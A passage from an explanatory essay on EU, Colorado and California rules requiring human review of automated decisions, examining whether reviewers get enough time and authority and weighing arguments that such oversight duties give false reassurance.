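Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The article doesn't mention the reviewer's authority, but under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, the reviewer must be able to change the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 guidance covers working conditions in more detail and includes time among a reviewer's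 needs, but it is advisory and leaves each organisation to decide how much time is enough.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include time, but the same article leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

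The Act does set a minimum number of reviewers in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. As in the Swedish clinics, the rule specifies how many people review a result but not how long they spend, so two hurried checks could satisfy it.

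### Review when it is commercially reasonable

Colorado's law covers automated decision-making technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and insurance. The state adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), someone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Whether review is commercially reasonable depends on factors including the potential harm to the person, the cost of review and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence.

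If cost and staffing count as factors, a company could benefit from having cut its reviewers. If the benefit office keeps four of its 40 staff, it can truthfully say that nobody is available. The workload also depends on how many people request a review. Suppose 2,000 of the office's 10,000 decisions a month are unfavourable. If 5% of the people affected ask for one, the 100 reviews would take 33 hours at 20 minutes each, or about a quarter of one person's month. A company would struggle to call that unreasonable. If half ask, the reviews would take 333 hours and nearly three people. The exemption therefore becomes easier to claim when many people object, which may be when the software is making the most mistakes.

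Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers read the act as excluding state and local governments, so a state benefit office in Colorado would not be covered. The act also excludes tools that only summarise, draft or organise information for a person to review. Some of the language-model drafts that take longest to check may therefore fall outside it.

The US Chamber of Commerce asked the state to give businesses more time to prepare in its letter *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). It requested at least 12 months after the final rules, a grace period or staged deadlines, and complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. That complaint has some force, since an estimate would have required the state to say how long it expected a meaningful review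 to take.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the AI company xAI has challenged it in court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law. Colorado's attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. Under these regulations, human involvement requires someone who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. They too let the company decide how long the review takes.

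### California's duties to corroborate and to read the record

In September 2026, California also passed SB 947, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer who relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the system's input data or other information, such as personnel files and interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

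An earlier version included a duty to carry out "an independent investigation" and gather supporting information, according to a June 2026 analysis by the California Legislature. The final law instead lets the reviewer work from the system's own data. Suppose software recommends dismissing a delivery driver because his van's tracker shows long unexplained stops. A reviewer who looks at the tracker's log will find the same stops and can confirm the output in a minute, but she would need to interview him to learn that he had been waiting at a customer's locked gate. The law also doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out, so some employers may argue that they don't need a reviewer.

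The penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful investigation costs $100 of staff time, the penalty alone justifies it only when the chance of being penalised exceeds one in five. Lawsuits by the authorities could cost much more, because the law also allows punitive damages and legal fees. Once the authorities show that an employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or that it didn't rely primarily on the system. Employers therefore have a strong reason to keep records of reviews, though a complete record doesn't guarantee that the review was thorough.

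California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, is more precise about what reviewers must do. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician, not an AI tool, may deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. State insurance rules also limit how many days an insurer may take to answer, which protects patients from delay but may add to the pressure on reviewers.

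Inspectors can check compliance with a law that names what the reviewer must consider, even if the law sets no minimum time. If logs show that a doctor signed 50 denials in a minute without opening a file, she can't have considered 50 medical histories. The same log would be little evidence of a violation if the law required only human involvement. However, SB 1120 doesn't cover the many employer health plans that pay claims from their own funds, because federal law governs them.

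### Whether oversight duties protect flawed systems

Green (2022) argues that rules like these can do harm. In his view, governments often treat human oversight as the safeguard that makes a risky algorithm acceptable. If the oversight is unreliable, the rule gives false reassurance and lets an agency adopt a system it couldn't otherwise justify. It also shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to the worker who failed to correct it.

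SB 947 requires an employer to tell a dismissed worker that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the automated system's output. The worker will probably take this as a sign of fairness, whether the reviewer spent a minute or an hour on the case.

The Swedish trial is evidence against the broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms. The radiologists rejected most of the software's extra-high-risk warnings and produced almost no more false alarms than double reading did. But they had expertise, freedom to disagree and reliable information about outcomes, which many of the reviewers Green has in mind lack. The trial also took place before the software was in routine use, which is close to what Green recommends. He wants an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit its case for public review, before adopting it.

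Defenders of oversight duties can also reply that a weak duty is better than none. If Cigna hadn't needed a doctor's signature, its software could have issued the same denials without one. Promises that clinicians would make the decisions have since helped patients take Cigna and UnitedHealth to court, so even a duty that fails to produce careful review can give people a way to challenge the lack of careful review. This reply is weaker where nobody can see how the review was done. A dismissed worker in California can ask for a description of the data the system used, but the law gives him no right to know how long the review took.

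Under Green's alternative, an agency could test its oversight with 40 well-rested caseworkers and then cut 36 of their posts once it had approval. If the agency had to publish every few months how many deliberately planted errors its reviewers caught, along with the number of cases per reviewer, the public could see whether oversight had got worse. Someone independent would have to choose the errors, because the agency could otherwise plant only easy ones.

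### Evidence that a rule lengthened reviews

No one seems to have published a comparison of reviewers' minutes per case before and after any of these laws. The unread job applications in the UK, Cigna's batch denials and the Polish clerks' near-automatic approvals all occurred where rules already gave people a role in the decision. These cases show that organisations can operate under such rules for years without giving reviewers time, though they don't show what would have happened without the rules.

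Fixed limits seem more likely to affect working time, although the evidence is indirect. Patent examiners' hours follow their office's time allowances, but those are an employer's policy rather than a legal duty to review automated decisions. The law does limit how many smear slides cytotechnologists can screen, but the ones in Indianapolis sped up while staying well below the limit. A limit that high has little effect on the pace of ordinary work.

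An employer that uses the same software to flag staff for dismissal in California and in a neighbouring state could use SB 947 to measure the effect of a legal duty directly. It could log how long reviewers spend on each case, and how often they reject the software's output, for the six months before and the six months after 1 July 2027. If reviews lengthened only in California, the law would be the likely cause. The employer would still have to investigate a random sample of the approved dismissals independently to learn whether the extra time had helped reviewers catch any mistakes.
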